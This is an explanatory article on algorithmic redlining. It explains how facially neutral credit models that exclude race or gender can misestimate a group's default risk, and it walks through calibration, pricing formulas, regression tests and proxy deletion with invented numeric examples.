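# Algorithmic redlining: how errors in estimating credit risk can disadvantage groups under facially neutral models

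## What is algorithmic redlining, and how does a credit model reach a decision?

Algorithmic redlining occurs when a credit model disadvantages a group of people even though its inputs exclude race, gender and every other protected attribute (a characteristic that lenders may not legally base decisions on). Lawyers call such a model facially neutral. The disadvantage arises when the model systematically misestimates the group's risk, or when its scores are too coarse to separate the group's good borrowers from its bad ones. Members of the group may be refused credit or charged a higher interest rate. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes this as a distinction between access and cost.

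### Redlining before algorithms

Algorithmic redlining is named after an older practice, redlining, which Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023) defines as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify. In the United States it fell hardest on Black neighbourhoods and the old cores of cities, and the federal government helped to make it standard. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which began insuring mortgages in 1934, was required to insure only "economically sound" loans. Its staff took this to exclude any property in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might come to live, on the theory that prices there could fall during a 15- or 20-year loan. The agency's 1938 *Underwriting Manual* warned against "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups" and recommended covenants to keep them out. Private banks took part, originating roughly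 half of the mortgages that the FHA insured between 1935 and 1941. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racially motivated redlining. That act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 are still the core of US fair-lending law.

The best-known documents from the period are the maps of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that refinanced struggling homeowners' mortgages from 1933 and whose surveyors shaded the lowest-rated districts red. Loan records cast doubt on the claim, made in Rice and Swesnik's *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring on Communities of Color* (2013) and elsewhere, that the HOLC's ratings spread redlining to private banks. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), which draws on more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, found that the HOLC had made 90% of its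 loans before its map project began and lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. The FHA largely excluded them from the start. In Baltimore, the paper found only 25 Black households with FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940, compared with hundreds of HOLC loans to Black borrowers. The HOLC also did not release its maps to private lenders, according to NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods*. The FHA is therefore the better model of redlining, because it treated the neighbourhood as evidence about the risk of a loan it was insuring and gave that evidence more weight than anything the applicant could show.

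### From application to offer

An automated lender bases its decisions on individual records. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, audits one such lender, a fintech platform (an online lending business built around software). The platform arranges unsecured personal loans, and no employee intervenes in the approval or the price.

When someone applies online for a loan, the lender's software assembles a file of conventional credit information and any less conventional data the lender has found useful. Fintech models often use thousands of variables. A conventional credit score summarizes a few kinds of information. According to Rice and Swesnik, the FICO score, which many US lenders use, gives payment history a weight of 35%, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and types of credit 10% each. The file does not include race or gender,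 and US law bars lenders from collecting either for loans other than mortgages.

The lender then enters the file into a risk model that it has fitted to past loans with known outcomes. The model outputs p, the estimated probability of default, meaning failure to repay the loan as agreed. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defines true risk as Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with file x who would default if they got the loan. A person's "true" risk in this sense depends on which variables the file contains. If the lender adds a variable, the same person is grouped with a different set of people, who have a different default rate.

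These estimates are rough. Coots and colleagues could not obtain the platform's own risk score, so they built a substitute from the same inputs and measured how well it ranked borrowers. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the substitute rated the defaulter as riskier about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

Approval comes next, and in the simplest design the lender compares p with a cutoff. The cutoff follows from what the lender stands to gain and lose. Suppose a repaid loan earns g per dollar and a defaulted loan loses l per dollar. Approval pays, on average, as long as (1 − p)g is greater than pl, which is the same as

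p < g / (g + l).

If a lender charges 20% interest on a one-year loan, loses the whole sum on default and has no other costs, it breaks even when the probability of default, p, is 0.20/1.20, or about 16.7%. It would therefore approve applicants whose estimated p is below that cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a more general version of this rule. The rule is appealing as a standard of fairness because every applicant faces the same cutoff, but this does little to make decisions fair if the estimates of p are wrong.

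Lenders can also charge riskier borrowers more, so the estimate feeds into the price as well. For a loan that falls due in a single payment after one year, with no recovery after default, the pricing rule is

(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1 + target return,

where r is the interest rate. The left side is the amount the lender expects back for each dollar lent: a probability 1 − p of receiving the dollar with interest, and otherwise nothing. If p is 10% and the target return is 8%, then 1 + r = 1.08/0.90 = 1.20, and the borrower pays 20%. Most of that 20% covers the loans that fail. At p = 5% the same target gives a rate of 13.7%, and at p = 20% it gives 35%. The curve steepens as it rises, so an error of one percentage point in p moves the rate by about 1.2 points near the 5% mark and by about 1.7 points near 20%. The rule can also produce a cutoff of its own, because a lender with this target that refuses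 to charge more than 35% has in effect decided to turn away anyone with an estimated risk above 20%.

Real loans run for years and borrowers repay them in instalments, which makes the timing of a default matter. The platform in the audit therefore prices on what it calls the cumulative loss rate, the share of the principal that it expects never to collect:

(1 / P₀) × Σ f(t) × (P_t − R_t).

Here P₀ is the sum lent, f(t) the probability of default in period t, P_t the principal still outstanding in that period, and R_t the amount the lender expects to recover. For example, a three-year loan might have default probabilities of 4%, 3% and 3% in successive years, with 100%, 70% and 40% of the principal outstanding in those years. With no recovery, the expected loss is 4% + 2.1% + 1.2%, or 7.3% of the principal, though the chance of default over the three years is 10%. For a loan with a single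 repayment and no recovery, the formula reduces to p, so the one-year rule is a fair guide to the logic.

The platform's target return also rises with the estimated loss rate, whereas the simple rule keeps it fixed at a figure such as 8%. This is what one would expect of a risk-averse lender. An overestimate of risk therefore raises the borrower's rate through both the allowance for default and the higher target return. The applicant then receives an offer with an amount and an annual percentage rate, and can accept it, decline it or ask for different terms.

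### What it means for the estimate to be right

Nobody can check a single person's 10%. The borrower either defaults or doesn't. What a lender can check is whether, among all the people with a score of 10%, about 10% default. A model that passes this check at every score is calibrated:

P(default | score = s) = s.

Calibration within groups asks for the same thing separately for every group g:

P(default | score = s, group = g) = s.

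Corbett-Davies and Goel use a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that people with the same score default at the same rate whatever their group. The rate need not equal the score. They point out that a score equal to one minus the true risk would meet this condition while ranking people in reverse order of risk. The formula above excludes that case, and it is the definition that matters for pricing because lenders use p directly to calculate the interest rate.

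Miscalibration is a systematic gap between a group's estimated and actual default rates. If members of the group with a score of 10% default at a rate of 6%, the model overestimates their risk, and if they default at 14%, it underestimates it. The gap has to be systematic because default rates in small samples vary by chance. Among fifty people with a score of 10%, for example, seven might default instead of the expected five even if the model is well calibrated.

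A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for the groups within it, because the groups' errors can cancel out. The following invented example applies the one-year pricing rule, with the 8% target, to 1,000 borrowers who all have a model score of 10%.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a score of 10% | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Actual defaults | 88 (11%) | 12 (6%) | 100 (10%) |
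| Interest rate they pay | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Interest rate that fits their actual risk | 21.3% | 14.9% | 20% |
| Lender's return | 6.8% | 12.8% | 8% |

The lender earns exactly its target, and a calibration check on the whole portfolio finds no error. Yet group B pays about five points too much, and group A a little over one point too little. Group B's error is larger because the two groups' errors cancel out in total, and group B has only 200 people to group A's 800.

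A member of group B whose real risk is 6% pays 20% interest. If the model also underestimates group A's risk by one percentage point lower down the scale, a member of group A with the same 6% risk has a score of 5% and pays 13.7%. If the lender had refused all applicants with scores of 10% or more, the borrower from group B would have received no loan, while the borrower from group A would have easily qualified. Although the model is accurate on average and doesn't use group membership as an input, its errors for a group lead to different terms for people of equal risk. One possible cause is that groups differ in risk in ways that the permitted inputs do not capture.

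### Where the phrase comes from, and what it covers

The word "redlining" dates from Chicago in the late 1960s. Planetizen's *Rethinking Redlining* credits community activists in the city, while Metropolitics' *Before Redlining and Beyond* credits John McKnight of the US Commission on Civil Rights, who was working with Martin Luther King Jr.'s staff. By the 1990s people were applying the term to technology. A 1994 report accused four regional telephone companies of bypassing poor and minority neighbourhoods as they built the "communications superhighway". The charge drew an indignant press release, which Richards circulated online as *Redlining Report is "Superficial," "Inadequate," Bell Official Says*. Freeland and Anthony's (2001) business-school case, *Electronic Redlining and the Information Superhighway*, took up a similar complaint that video services left out poor and rural areas.

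Concern about digital redlining extended to credit as lenders and data brokers gathered more personal information. In 2014, a White House working group warned that companies could use big data to "digitally redline" unwanted groups, including recipients of credit (Orrick, *White House Big Data Review Addresses Discrimination, Privacy Risks*, 2014). In *The Color of Algorithms*, Allen (2019) used "algorithmic redlining" for any computational process that limits access to housing by race or socioeconomic status, and called the definition "intentionally broad". Regulators adopted both terms. In October 2021, Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, promised to watch for digital redlining "disguised through so-called neutral algorithms" (*Remarks of Director Rohit Chopra*). He was announcing a case against Trustmark National Bank in Memphis that concerned conventional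 redlining and did not involve an algorithm.

Researchers on credit and fairness use the term more narrowly, but not all in the same way. For Coots and colleagues, "an algorithmic variant of redlining" occurs when systematic errors in estimating risk lead a lender to favour or disfavour a group, as in the table above. They cite Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), the journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. In the 2018 version, Corbett-Davies and Goel compare redlining to a different fault. A score based only on the applicant's zip code can match each group's default rate and still lead a lender to refuse creditworthy people who live in risky areas. The term therefore covers both scores that are wrong on average for a group and scores too coarse to separate good risks from bad.

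The Federal Reserve's enforcement definition, reproduced by Federal Reserve History, is narrower than both uses. It requires that the lender act because of the race or another prohibited characteristic of an area's residents. An error in a risk estimate can help or harm a group, although the history of the word "redlining" suggests that Black borrowers must be the ones harmed. The model that Coots and colleagues rebuilt underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, which favoured them, and overestimated the risk of women, which disadvantaged them.

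## How does it differ from intentional discrimination and from using race or gender directly?

Algorithmic redlining accounts for only some of the ways a lender can give a group worse terms. The table below separates five situations by whether the lender means to treat the group differently, whether group membership directly affects the decision, and whether people of equal risk get different terms. A direct effect is the change in a decision if only the protected attribute given to the decision-maker changed. Risk means the chance of default given everything available about the applicant, including group membership, even if the lender ignores some of it. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) measures risk this way because an estimate that leaves out gender can be wrong for women.

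| Situation | Lending example | Intent? | Direct effect? | Different terms at equal risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | A lender refuses women it knows to be good risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical discrimination | A lender puts gender in its model because gender helps to predict default | Yes, but to predict risk | Yes | No, if the estimates are right |
| Exclusion by a neutral rule | A lender refuses a zip code in order to avoid its Black residents | Yes | No | Yes |
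| Unintended error | A model without gender overestimates women's risk, so women pay more | No | No | Yes |
| Accurate but unequal outcomes | One accurate cutoff approves 70% of one group and 50% of another | No | No | No |

Algorithmic redlining, as Coots and colleagues use the phrase, is the unintended error.

### Prejudice, ignorance and prediction

Economists call discrimination out of prejudice "taste-based", an idea that comes from Gary Becker. In his encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker describes people who will give up resources to avoid employing, lending to or educating members of a group. He measures the strength of their prejudice by how much they will forfeit. On a one-year loan at 20% interest, an applicant with a 5% risk of default earns the lender, on average, 0.95 × 0.20 − 0.05, or 14 cents per dollar lent. A lender that turns her away because she is a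 woman gives up those 14 cents.

The cost of discriminating can disappear when prices cannot adjust. Becker's examples are minimum wages and equal-pay laws, which can prevent prejudiced employers from saving money by hiring the workers they dislike. A cap on interest rates could have a similar effect in lending. If the cap left a lender with more good applicants than money to lend, the lender could reject all the women among them without losing money.

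A prejudiced lender might also accept the applicant but demand a higher return than it does from others. This is hard to distinguish from an error in estimating risk. In the invented portfolio above, the model overestimated group B's risk, so the group's loans returned 12.8% instead of the 8% target. A lender that estimated risk perfectly but disliked group B, and wanted an extra 4.8 percentage points to lend to it, would have charged the same 20% and earned the same return.

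Becker's original concept of taste-based discrimination covered both prejudice and ignorance. Corbett-Davies and Goel quote his 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*, which includes decision-makers who are not prejudiced but "ignorant of their true efficiency". They keep this broad sense but note that some economists have since reinterpreted the term as requiring intent, citing Bertrand and colleagues (2005). The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* also uses a narrower definition, in which a person with such a taste would pay to keep a social or psychological distance from the group. A lender that has no such wish but whose software overestimates women's risk discriminates in Becker's original sense but not in the narrower one. An unusually profitable group is therefore a sign that the lender held it to a stricter standard, but showing prejudice would require more evidence.

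The two causes probably also differ in how long they last. Becker thought competition often weakens the effects of prejudice, since an unprejudiced firm can profit from the people whom others avoid. An error that comes from leaving out gender is harder for competition to remove, because the law keeps gender out of every lender's model. A rival with similar data is likely to make a similar mistake unless it finds a permitted variable that others have missed.

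In statistical discrimination, a decision-maker openly uses a protected attribute for a purpose other than prejudice. Corbett-Davies and Goel's example is a car insurer that charges men more because they have more accidents. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants with identical files, and that 8% of the women and 12% of the men would default. Under the one-year pricing rule with an 8% target, the lender would charge the women 17.4% and the men 22.7% if it used gender. Without gender, it would estimate every applicant's risk at 10% and charge them all 20%.

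A lender that ignores gender charges equal prices to people with equal files, while one that uses gender charges equal prices to people of equal risk, so both can claim to treat like cases alike. No lender can do both when gender helps predict risk beyond what the file shows. The case for statistical discrimination also depends on the lender being right about the group. If it wrongly believes that women default more often, it will overcharge them, and the direct effect of gender will then come with unequal terms for people of equal risk.

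### Neutral rules and unequal outcomes

A lender can intentionally exclude a group without mentioning that group. In the version of redlining that Jung and colleagues describe, lenders denied mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who compared Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood would find no gap in denial rates, because lenders were excluding people by neighbourhood. The FHA, by contrast, openly used race to predict property values.

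A bank today could discriminate intentionally by basing its credit score on zip code, as Corbett-Davies and Goel describe, and deliberately leaving out income and credit history. They add that an inexperienced designer could leave out the same variables by accident. The two models would be identical, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as emails or planning documents. Jung and colleagues make a similar point about constitutional cases, where statistics typically need support from documents that show an illegitimate motive.

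Unequal approval rates are weaker evidence than they look. Auditors often calculate the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. In the table's last example, it is 50/70, or 0.71. An accurate lender would produce that ratio if 50% of one group and 70% of the other had risks below the cutoff. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, connect this kind of ratio with the "80% rule" in employment cases, but they say that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants.

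An equal ratio doesn't guarantee that applicants with the same risk get the same decision, either. Suppose 80% of women and 70% of men have risks below the cutoff, but the model overestimates the risk of enough women to lower their approval rate to 70%. The ratio is then 1, even though a tenth of all women are denied loans that men with the same risk receive.

Accurate estimates can still perpetuate injustice. Gillis, in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), distinguishes between "biased world" inputs, which reflect existing disadvantage, and "biased measurement" inputs, which describe the borrower inaccurately. If employers underpay women, a woman's lower income is a "biased world" input. A lender that records her income correctly, and finds that it predicts default, may estimate her risk accurately and charge her more because her employer underpaid her. Fixing the model's errors would not settle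 whether the lender should act on that estimate. *The Arity of Disparity*, a paper on fair-lending law, draws a similar distinction between equal outcomes and equal validity, and argues that efforts to improve one can often worsen the other.

In US law, disparate treatment covers decisions that a lender intentionally bases on a protected attribute, including prejudice, statistical discrimination and deliberate exclusion by a neutral rule. Disparate impact covers unintended error and unequal outcomes from accurate estimates, though a lender can defend the latter as a reflection of creditworthiness. President Trump has directed agencies to stop using disparate impact liability (Banks et al., 2026, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*).

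### Why a regression finds no effect of race

The most common statistical check for discrimination is a regression. An analyst predicts the interest rate from income, credit history and other relevant facts, adds a variable for race, and checks whether its coefficient differs from zero. Kumar and colleagues report that federal agencies consider tests that control for creditworthiness more appropriate than a simple comparison of approval rates. The method suits decisions by loan officers, who can see an applicant and may react to her race. But a facially neutral model doesn't use race, so the coefficient will be zero if the regression fully controls for the model's inputs.

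Let X stand for all the model's inputs, and f(X) for the price the lender calculates from them. The analyst fits

price = h(X) + β × group,

where h is whatever function of the inputs the regression allows, and β is the remaining price gap between groups. Now take two applicants with the same X, one from each group. Both pay f(X), because nothing else enters the lender's formula. If h can reproduce f, it accounts for every price exactly and leaves β nothing to explain, so β = 0. (The argument needs some such pairs to exist. If the inputs identified everyone's group perfectly, the regression could not estimate β at all.)

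Because this argument doesn't involve default, β would be zero whether the lender's risk estimates were excellent or far too high for most women. In the invented portfolio, everyone with a score of 10% pays 20%, so there is no gap between groups at that score. The analyst finds a gap of 6.3 points only by comparing people whose actual risk is 6%.

Coots and colleagues say that such a regression "correctly" finds no effect, and they are right that race had no direct effect on the price, which is what the regression tests. But this result does not prove that people of equal risk paid equal prices. Showing that requires a test that uses risk or repayment, such as a comparison of profits.

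The zero also depends on controlling for X in the right form. The pricing curve bends upwards, so an analyst who fits a straight line to it can find a racial gap that doesn't exist. Suppose half of group A has a score of 5% and half a score of 20%, while everyone in group B has a score of 10%. Group A's rates are 13.7% and 35%, and a straight line between them passes through 20.8% at a score of 10%. Group B pays 20%, so the regression would show a 0.8-point discount for group B, although the lender used one formula for everybody.

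### When the analyst lacks some of the inputs

Outside researchers rarely have all of X, and the missing variables can move the coefficient on race away from zero for reasons unrelated to race. This is omitted-variable bias. Jung and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who considers payment history that the researcher's data do not record. If payment history differs between racial groups, the regression can suggest discrimination where there is none. They call the problem "the rule rather than the exception" because nobody can measure everything that bears on a decision.

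In a simple case, the size of the bias is easy to work out. Say that a lender sets the rate from income and missed payments, and adds γ percentage points for each missed payment. The researcher sees only income. At the same income, members of group B have missed δ more payments on average than members of group A. The regression then gives

β = γ × δ.

If the lender added two percentage points for each missed payment, and group B missed half a payment more on average, β is one percentage point even though the lender never used race. A regression that included both race and missed payments would have given a β of zero. If group B had missed fewer payments than the other group, β would have been negative and could have hidden a real surcharge of the same size.

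The one-point gap also doesn't show whether group B paid too much. The extra point is a fair price for extra risk if missed payments predict default equally well in both groups. But missed payments may predict default less well in group B, perhaps because more of its members missed one for a temporary reason. In that case the lender overcharged the group, even though the coefficient is still one point. Coots and colleagues point out that fintech lenders make the problem worse because their many variables are often proprietary.

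Adding more controls can lead to the opposite error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. The standard illustration is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule kept many Black employees from promotion and had little to do with the work. Ayres, whom Jung and colleagues quote, observes that controlling for diplomas would probably have shrunk the racial gap in a regression. A smaller gap would not have justified the diploma requirement, because the requirement was the practice being challenged.

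Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011, comparing people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk. This gap was substantially larger than the one found by a regression that controlled for every available variable.

In lending, a borrower's zip code may help predict risk and is almost certainly correlated with race. Leaving it out of an analysis risks omitted-variable bias, but including it may hide the effect under investigation. Ayres suggests including such variables but capping their coefficients at a level that risk can justify. Jung and colleagues object that the cap is hard to choose and defend in practice. They instead estimate risk from all the available data and then control only for that estimate, so a zip code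 counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. This method still cannot rule out omitted-variable bias, so they add a separate step to test how sensitive the results are to it.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

Economists have often equated discrimination with the direct effect, which would place algorithmic redlining outside the concept altogether. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, propose a wider definition. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats two people with the same observed information differently because of their group. Total discrimination is the difference in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups. Systemic discrimination is the part of it that comes through the information, for example because one group's test scores or credit histories understate its ability. On average,

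total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination.

A facially neutral lender has a direct term of zero, so any total discrimination is systemic.

An experiment by Bohren and colleagues with hiring managers illustrates the difference. It drew on an earlier study in which Black applicants for entry-level jobs did worse than equally qualified white applicants. The researchers wrote one set of résumés with white names and the amount of work experience that white applicants would have accumulated, and a second set with Black names and the same experience. A third set had Black names and less experience, reflecting what Black applicants would have accumulated after such treatment. Managers rated the first two sets about the same, but rated the third roughly 20% of a standard deviation lower than the first. A study that held work experience constant would have missed nearly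 all of this gap, much as a regression on X misses a lender's errors.

Whether miscalibration counts as systemic discrimination depends on what "equally qualified" means, and Bohren and colleagues insist that researchers state their choice. If it means having the same file, a neutral lender never discriminates. If it means having the same actual risk, miscalibration fits the definition, and the 6.3-point gap at a risk of 6% in the invented portfolio is entirely systemic. Defining it by the eventual outcome, and so comparing everyone who repaid, would also count accurate pricing as discrimination. For example, if one group's members all have a 5% risk and another's all have a 20% risk, those who repay will have paid 13.7% interest in the first group and 35% in the second. Actual risk is therefore the better choice for separating errors from real differences in risk.

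Bohren and colleagues describe systemic discrimination as the result of discrimination in other decisions, such as schooling, hiring or earlier lending. Their formula is broader, since it requires only that equally qualified groups differ in the information the decision-maker sees. If women default less often than men with the same files because of some difference in habits, the resulting overcharge to women satisfies the formula but fits the description poorly. Calling miscalibration systemic discrimination in the full sense therefore requires evidence about what caused the difference, which a calibration check cannot provide.

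The framework is most useful for separating two faults in the information itself. The first, signal inflation, occurs when people of equal ability look better on paper in one group than in another. In lending, this makes scores wrong on average for a group. A decision-maker who knows the size of the bias can correct for it, but only by treating the groups differently, which is direct discrimination in the opposite direction. The second, imprecision, occurs when the information separates good applicants from bad less well in one group. Bohren and colleagues mention borrowers whose credit histories are less informative because lenders discriminated against them earlier. Imprecise information hurts the group's best applicants, who look more ordinary than they are, and can help its worst. Adjusting the decision rule cannot remove this disparity. The lender has to collect better information about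 the group or ignore some of what it knows about everyone else.

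## Why would a model that never sees race or gender misjudge a group's risk?

When applicants from two groups have identical files but default at different rates, as the men and women did in the example of statistical discrimination, a lender that ignores group membership can only estimate their risk as an average of the two rates. A little algebra shows how far that average is from each group's own rate.

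### One estimate for two groups

Let x stand for the contents of a file. Among applicants with file x, a share a(x) of group A and a share b(x) of group B would default. If group A makes up a fraction q of these applicants, the default rate for all of them together is

p(x) = q·a(x) + (1 − q)·b(x).

A blind model, meaning one fitted without protected attributes, can do no better than p(x), even with unlimited data on past loans. Subtracting each group's own rate gives the errors, where a positive number is an overestimate:

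error for A = p(x) − a(x) = (1 − q)·(b(x) − a(x))

error for B = p(x) − b(x) = −q·(b(x) − a(x)).

An overestimate of one group's risk always comes with an underestimate of the other's, because the two errors add up to zero when weighted by the groups' shares (q and 1 − q).

Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. Of these, 200 are in group A, which defaults at a rate of 14%, and 800 are in group B, which defaults at 9%. A model without group data estimates a 10% risk for everyone (0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 9%), which is four points too low for A and one point too high for B. The lender therefore expects 20 defaults from A and 80 from B, but gets 28 and 72. Under the one-year pricing rule with an 8% target, everyone pays 20% interest, though accurate rates would be 25.6% for A and 18.7% for B.

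As in the earlier portfolio, the smaller group has the larger error per person, but its size doesn't determine whether the error harms it. If A defaulted at 9% and B at 14%, the blind estimate would be 13%, and A would pay too much because its default rate is below the estimate. The relevant size is the group's share of people with that particular file, so a national minority can be the larger group at some values of x.

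*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem with medical data. A blind model, which used only age and body mass index to estimate the diabetes risk of 18,000 US patients, underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated that of White patients. For example, it gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, below the 1.5% at which screening becomes worthwhile. Asian patients with that estimate had diabetes at a rate of nearly 2%. A model that also used race and ethnicity did not make these errors.

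Errors like these barely affect a model's overall accuracy, so a lender that tunes its model for accuracy has little reason to notice them. One common measure is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). In the example, it is 0.0900 for the blind estimate. Using the correct 14% and 9% would lower it to 0.0896, an improvement of less than half a percent. Real credit models behave similarly. When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their substitute model, it rated a defaulter as riskier than a repayer 66.7% of the time, up from 66.5%. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning* reports that splitting a lender's model by gender allocated credit more fairly without substantively affecting predictive performance.

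### Inputs that reveal the group

The error is zero if applicants with the same file have the same risk in both groups, so that a(x) = b(x). It is also zero if the file reveals the group, because q is then 0 or 1 and the blind estimate is the default rate of the only group with that file.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) uses a measure of miscalibration that reflects both conditions. At each score, the measure multiplies the gap between the groups' default rates by q(1 − q), where q is now one group's share of the people with that score, and weights the result by how common the score is. The factor q(1 − q) is largest when the two groups are equally common and zero when only one is present. In the example it is 0.16, and multiplying it by the five-point gap gives 0.8 points, which corresponds to the eight defaults per 1,000 applicants that the blind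 estimate shifts from A to B.

The error can grow under a popular reform, deleting proxies (permitted inputs that carry information about a protected attribute), because the model is less able to tell the groups apart without them. Suppose the 1,000 applicants live on two sides of a city. Where they live doesn't affect their risk, so group A defaults at 14% and group B at 9% on both sides.

| | Group A | Group B | Blind estimate | Error for A | Error for B |
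|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North side | 160 people | 40 people | 13% | −1 point | +4 points |
| South side | 40 people | 760 people | 9.25% | −4.75 points | +0.25 points |
| Average with neighbourhood in the file | 200 people | 800 people | 10% | −1.75 points | +0.44 points |
| Neighbourhood deleted | 200 people | 800 people | 10% | −4 points | +1 point |

Removing neighbourhood from the model more than doubles the average error for each group. But when it is included, the model overestimates risk by four points for the 40 members of group B who live on the north side, because most of their neighbours belong to A. This is uncomfortably close to the old redlining. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) cites Pope and Sydnor's explanation that a model that leaves out group membership can put too much weight on inputs correlated with it. Here the model adds 3.75 points for living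 on the north side, although moving house would not change anyone's risk.

Deciding which predictors to delete is also difficult. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly all common predictors are at least partly correlated with group membership, and that many of them are legitimate evidence.

Removing an input can look like an improvement if the auditor uses a different measure. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) examined how often a default model correctly identified people who went on to default. It identified 72.8% of low-income defaulters but only 56.0% of high-income ones, a gap of 16.9 points. Removing income from the inputs narrowed the gap to 7.5 points. But these figures cover only people who defaulted, so a lender can't use them to check whether its estimates match the default rate of either income group.

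### From the best estimate to a real model

All the errors so far belong to the best possible blind estimate. A real model's output, f(x), can differ from that estimate, so the full error for group A is

f(x) − a(x) = [p(x) − a(x)] + [f(x) − p(x)].

The difference p(x) − a(x) arises because the model doesn't see race or gender, and it has the opposite sign for the other group. The difference f(x) − p(x) is the same for everyone with file x, so it creates a gap between groups only if one group has more of the affected files. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a model erring differently for otherwise similar members of two groups and one group being concentrated where the model errs for everyone.

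A lender can bring f(x) closer to p(x) by collecting data on more loans of the same kind. That can't close the gap between p(x) and a(x), which depends on what the file contains.

### Missing predictors

The simplest reason why applicants with identical files can differ in risk is that the files leave out something important, such as savings or relatives who could cover a missed instalment. Suppose applicants with such a cushion default 6% of the time and applicants without one default 16% of the time, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of group A and 30% of group B lack a cushion, the groups default at 14% and 9%, as in the main example.

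Group membership helps to predict default here only because the lender doesn't know who has a cushion. If the lender recorded who has one, the blind model would estimate each applicant's risk at 6% or 16% and would be right for both groups. Without that information, the model underestimates the risk of the group in which fewer people have a cushion and overestimates the risk of the other group, even if it is trained on a million more loans with the same inputs.

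Coots and colleagues suggest that the errors they found in their audit may arise because borrowers with similar incomes differ in their social capital and in the informal support they can call on when money is short. This is one of many possible explanations, and they did not test it. Adding race and gender to their model corrected its calibration, which shows that the groups' risks differed given the platform's inputs, but does not show why.

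There is stronger evidence that credit files lack relevant information, though not about what is missing. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data and counted payments 90 or more days late over the following four years. At age 25, Black people were 23% more likely to have a payment that late than White people with the same credit score. The gap narrowed by age 30, as payment histories grew, and then stayed about the same at later ages. This is what we would expect if longer histories supplied some, but not all, of the missing information.

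Wealth may well explain some of the rest. However, Bakker and colleagues found that income and wealth together explain at most 10–35% of the raw gaps in repayment between groups. Those gaps differ from miscalibration, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a lender could fix its errors by asking about savings.

### Inputs that predict differently

The same input can also be stronger evidence of risk in one group than in another. Ayres uses the term "subgroup validity" to mean that inputs are equally predictive across groups. Subgroup validity could fail if, for example, groups A and B both default at 10% overall, but members of A more often miss a payment for a temporary reason, such as a short gap between jobs.

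| | Group A | Actual default rate, A | Group B | Actual default rate, B | Blind estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment | 100 people | 12% | 200 people | 22% | 18.7% |
| No missed payments | 100 people | 8% | 600 people | 6% | 6.3% |

The blind model overestimates group A's risk by 6.7 percentage points among people with a missed payment and underestimates it by 1.7 points among those without one. On average it puts A's risk at 12.5% instead of 10%, partly because half of A's members have a missed payment, compared with a quarter of B's. Training the model on more loans wouldn't help, since it already has the correct average risk, for both groups combined, among people with a missed payment and among those without one.

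Here, unlike with the neighbourhood, deleting the input would remove the average error. Every applicant would get an estimate of 10%, which matches the average default rate in both groups. But the lender would then offer the same terms to members of group B with a 22% risk of default and those with a 6% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel say designers often exclude inputs whose predictive power differs between groups. They accept this may be reasonable in practice, but warn that discarding information can lead to redlining through coarse scores.

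An input can predict risk differently for different groups because of how it was measured. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this feature bias and give the example of a model that uses drug arrests to predict crime. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, an arrest is weaker evidence of risk for a Black defendant, and a model that doesn't see race will overestimate that defendant's risk.

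In about two million US mortgage applications from 2018, Tenev found signs that predictive power differs between groups. Lenders denied Hispanic or Latino applicants more often overall, but among applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 80%, they denied 75% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 80% of the others. Tenev suggests a similar pattern could arise if heavily indebted applicants from one group tended to have steadier jobs, a difference lenders can see but the public data don't include. The data cover lenders' decisions, so they don't establish that default risk followed the same pattern.

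In the Dominican Republic, 93% of women received higher credit scores from separate models for men and women than from a pooled one, according to the research organization IPA (2019). Pooling evidently hurt most of these women. But a separate model changes both the average score and the weight on each input, so this figure alone can't show whether the inputs predicted risk differently for men and women or the women were simply safer borrowers than men with the same credit files.

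### What counts as a default

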